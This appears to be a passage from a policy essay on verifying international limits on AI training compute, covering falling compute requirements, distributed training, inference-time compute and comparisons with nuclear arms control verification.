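Better designs have somewhat reduced the plutonium needed for a bomb. The computing needed for a given level of AI ability has fallen much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. It estimates that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take this much in two years:

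10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The table shows how long that training would take on H100 chips at 40% of full speed.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | With 10,000 chips | With 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 16 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 32 hours | 13 days |

A site with 1,000 chips is probably too small for satellites to find. Today it would be nearly useless for a run of this kind, but in two years it could finish one in a few months.

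A computing threshold of 10²⁶ is already too high to cover many leading models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. backslashN calls this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing. A reply on the same page notes that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models may have used more.

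The sixfold estimate is also uncertain. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a sixtyfold gain each year, which would bring 10²⁶ down to about 3 × 10²² in two years. One critic objects that this result depends mostly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of computing. The sixfold figure seems more useful for a treaty, because a competent cheater would start from the best known methods and could only gain from improvements on those. But progress may be accelerating. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If efficiency also improved twice as fast, a sixfold gain would take six months.

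There are also reasons to expect a slower fall at small hidden sites. Many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a real example. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one in 2017–2018, and its advantage grows with scale. Another large gain, in 2022, can't be repeated, because it came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided computing between model size and the amount of training text.

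A limit on chips might also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need chips for experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled this effect by assuming that spending on computing feeds algorithmic progress. They measured AI's abilities by METR's "time horizon", which is the length of task AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. In their model, slower growth in computing means proportionally slower growth in the time horizon. But they assume that AI cannot keep improving itself through better software alone. Barnett (2025) suggests that a limit might slow discovery less. Of the 36 innovations it examined from two leading AI models, researchers could have developed about half with no more than eight H100 chips.

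A cheater may be able to steal the methods for training AI instead of discovering them. McCandlish's figure covers individual training runs and leaves out the experiments that taught Anthropic how to do those runs. Someone who stole the methods could skip most of those experiments. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project and concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under security like that at Los Alamos.

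### One training run at several sites

In ordinary large-scale training, the chips combine their results after every step. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters is trained across several sites, each site sends two bytes per parameter at every step, and a step takes ten seconds. Each site then needs a connection of 160 gigabits per second. Under a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. If they combine them every 500 steps, the average data rate falls to 0.32 gigabits per second, which an ordinary business connection can carry.

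Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several of its own data centers in 2023. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers spread over three continents, using roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP and keeping the chips in use about 83% of the time. This run was far smaller than those for leading models, but it is two years old and had modest funding, so it shows a minimum for what is possible today.

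Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training over slow connections will make any given threshold harder to enforce, because developers can use smaller buildings and even consumer graphics chips. A fast network would also be a weaker sign that a data center is used for training. If an owner split 10,000 chips among ten sites, each site would use about one megawatt and could pass for an ordinary commercial building.

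Splitting a training run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, though. The owner would still have to get all 10,000 past a chip register, and each extra site needs staff and equipment. If each of ten sites had an independent 10% chance of discovery, inspectors would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one. Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for satellite monitoring than for chip accounting, provided the register also covers consumer chips or those chips remain impractical for large runs.

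### Ability that depends on how the model is used

A missile's range and a nerve agent's toxicity are much the same whoever owns them. What an AI model can do depends partly on how much computing its user spends. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, and the user has a reliable way to recognize a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

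1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The user has run 100 times as much computation without changing the weights. In practice, the gain is often smaller because attempts at the same problem tend to fail in similar ways and many answers are hard to check.

Reasoning models use this kind of computing to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing could therefore support almost 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

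A cap on training would not limit any of this growth. A safety test would also have to specify how much computing the model could use, because a user with a larger budget might get abilities that the testers never saw. A limit on total computing would cover both training and use.

Such a limit would apply to many owners who aren't at the frontier. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the best-funded frontier developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing. Inspectors looking for a forbidden run would have to distinguish it from scientific work, customer services and smaller companies' models.

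Developers could make verification easier by disclosing how they divide their computing. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes such reports and promises to let independent evaluators monitor its figures. This would help with cooperative companies, but inspectors would still need to verify the totals at a site whose owner might lie.

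### Too valuable to switch off

Nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, as Horowitz and Kahn note, and most countries have never built a reactor. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI. AI's commercial value makes a limit more expensive and harder to enforce. If a government asked a rival to shut down a suspicious data center during an investigation, the rival could answer that hospitals and banks relied on it, and this might well be true.

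The companies that own the chips also compete with one another, so each would worry that inspections would burden it more than its rivals. In nuclear negotiations, countries without nuclear weapons similarly feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. According to Baker, the nuclear powers eased this fear by volunteering to accept IAEA safeguards on their own commercial plants. The United States could make a similar offer for its AI companies. Equal treatment would make inspections fairer, but it would not reduce the cost of giving up a profitable product.

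### Is nonproliferation the wrong model?

Horowitz and Kahn think differences like these make the nuclear framework a poor basis for governing AI. They see nuclear nonproliferation as an export cartel, which can succeed only if its members control something nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn argue that chips don't, because smugglers already get around export controls, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms can partly replace hardware. They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for a technology that most countries already have.

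Their objection is strong against a plan to keep AI away from most of the world, but weaker against an agreement between the United States and China. Both already have the technology, so their agreement would be more like a missile treaty. Smuggling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the export controls that smugglers have beaten did not follow each chip from the factory to a monitored building. Smuggling would be harder if inspectors did this, and large-scale training still requires chips that only a few factories can make. Chinese production would not defeat this system if China was a party and admitted inspectors to its factories.

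Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into preventing the use of monitored chips to break the rules, keeping new chips from escaping the system, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the computing needed for a violation falls, because inspectors can monitor each chip individually, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. So a concentrated supply chain can keep more chips from escaping, but it can't remove those that escaped before the agreement began.

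Horowitz and Kahn also point out that having even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. This helps verification, because if a small violation brings only a small advantage, inspectors can miss some violations without disaster, as under the missile treaties. The exception would be a breakthrough that gave its owner a lasting lead, which they consider possible but unproven.

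Specialists in nuclear policy have made related criticisms. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Panda and the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche criticized the comparison in a 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*. In a later podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argued that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Domestic rules would give an international system something to build on, since inspectors can't check records that no law requires companies to keep. But a government may refuse to restrain its own companies until it can check a rival's, so work on verification probably can't wait until domestic rules are finished. Panda, writing with McKeon, nevertheless counts verification among the subjects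 on which nuclear experience offers useful guidance.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of the works don't depend on the two technologies being alike. Some use nuclear history as a warning. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it because, according to one of the works, it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A freeze on AI chips could look much the same to China, since American companies own most of the chips.

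### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker's 2023 study makes the most detailed case that nuclear experience is encouraging for AI. It lists the political objections that nuclear arms control had to overcome to make verification possible, including secrecy, cost and a lack of legal precedent. It argues that preparation could reduce each one to a level that some successful nuclear verification system has already managed.

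The two main preparations are to develop secure, affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and to set up an initial system, even an incomplete one, whose powers governments can easily expand. The history of safeguards supports starting with an incomplete system. The IAEA began with research reactors, expanded to all declared nuclear plants in the 1960s and 1970s, and began looking for secret ones only in the 1990s. The superpowers likewise accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

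Baker is optimistic only about verifying training that needs thousands of specialized chips. Baker acknowledges that algorithms and data are harder to track, and that nuclear arms control offers no obvious precedent for checking what software does. Baker also expected governments to be less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons, because in 2023 they gave AI risks a fairly low priority.

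The argument is persuasive within those limits, but neither preparation is complete, and the limits could matter more each year as compute requirements fall. Ansari cites an estimate that secure measuring devices inside chips would take at least five and a half years to develop and deploy widely. If training methods kept becoming six times as efficient every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 5 × 10²¹ by then. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored sites, could finish that training in under ten days. Governments that wait for perfect chips are relying on this trend to slow before then, which it may well do, especially for small runs.
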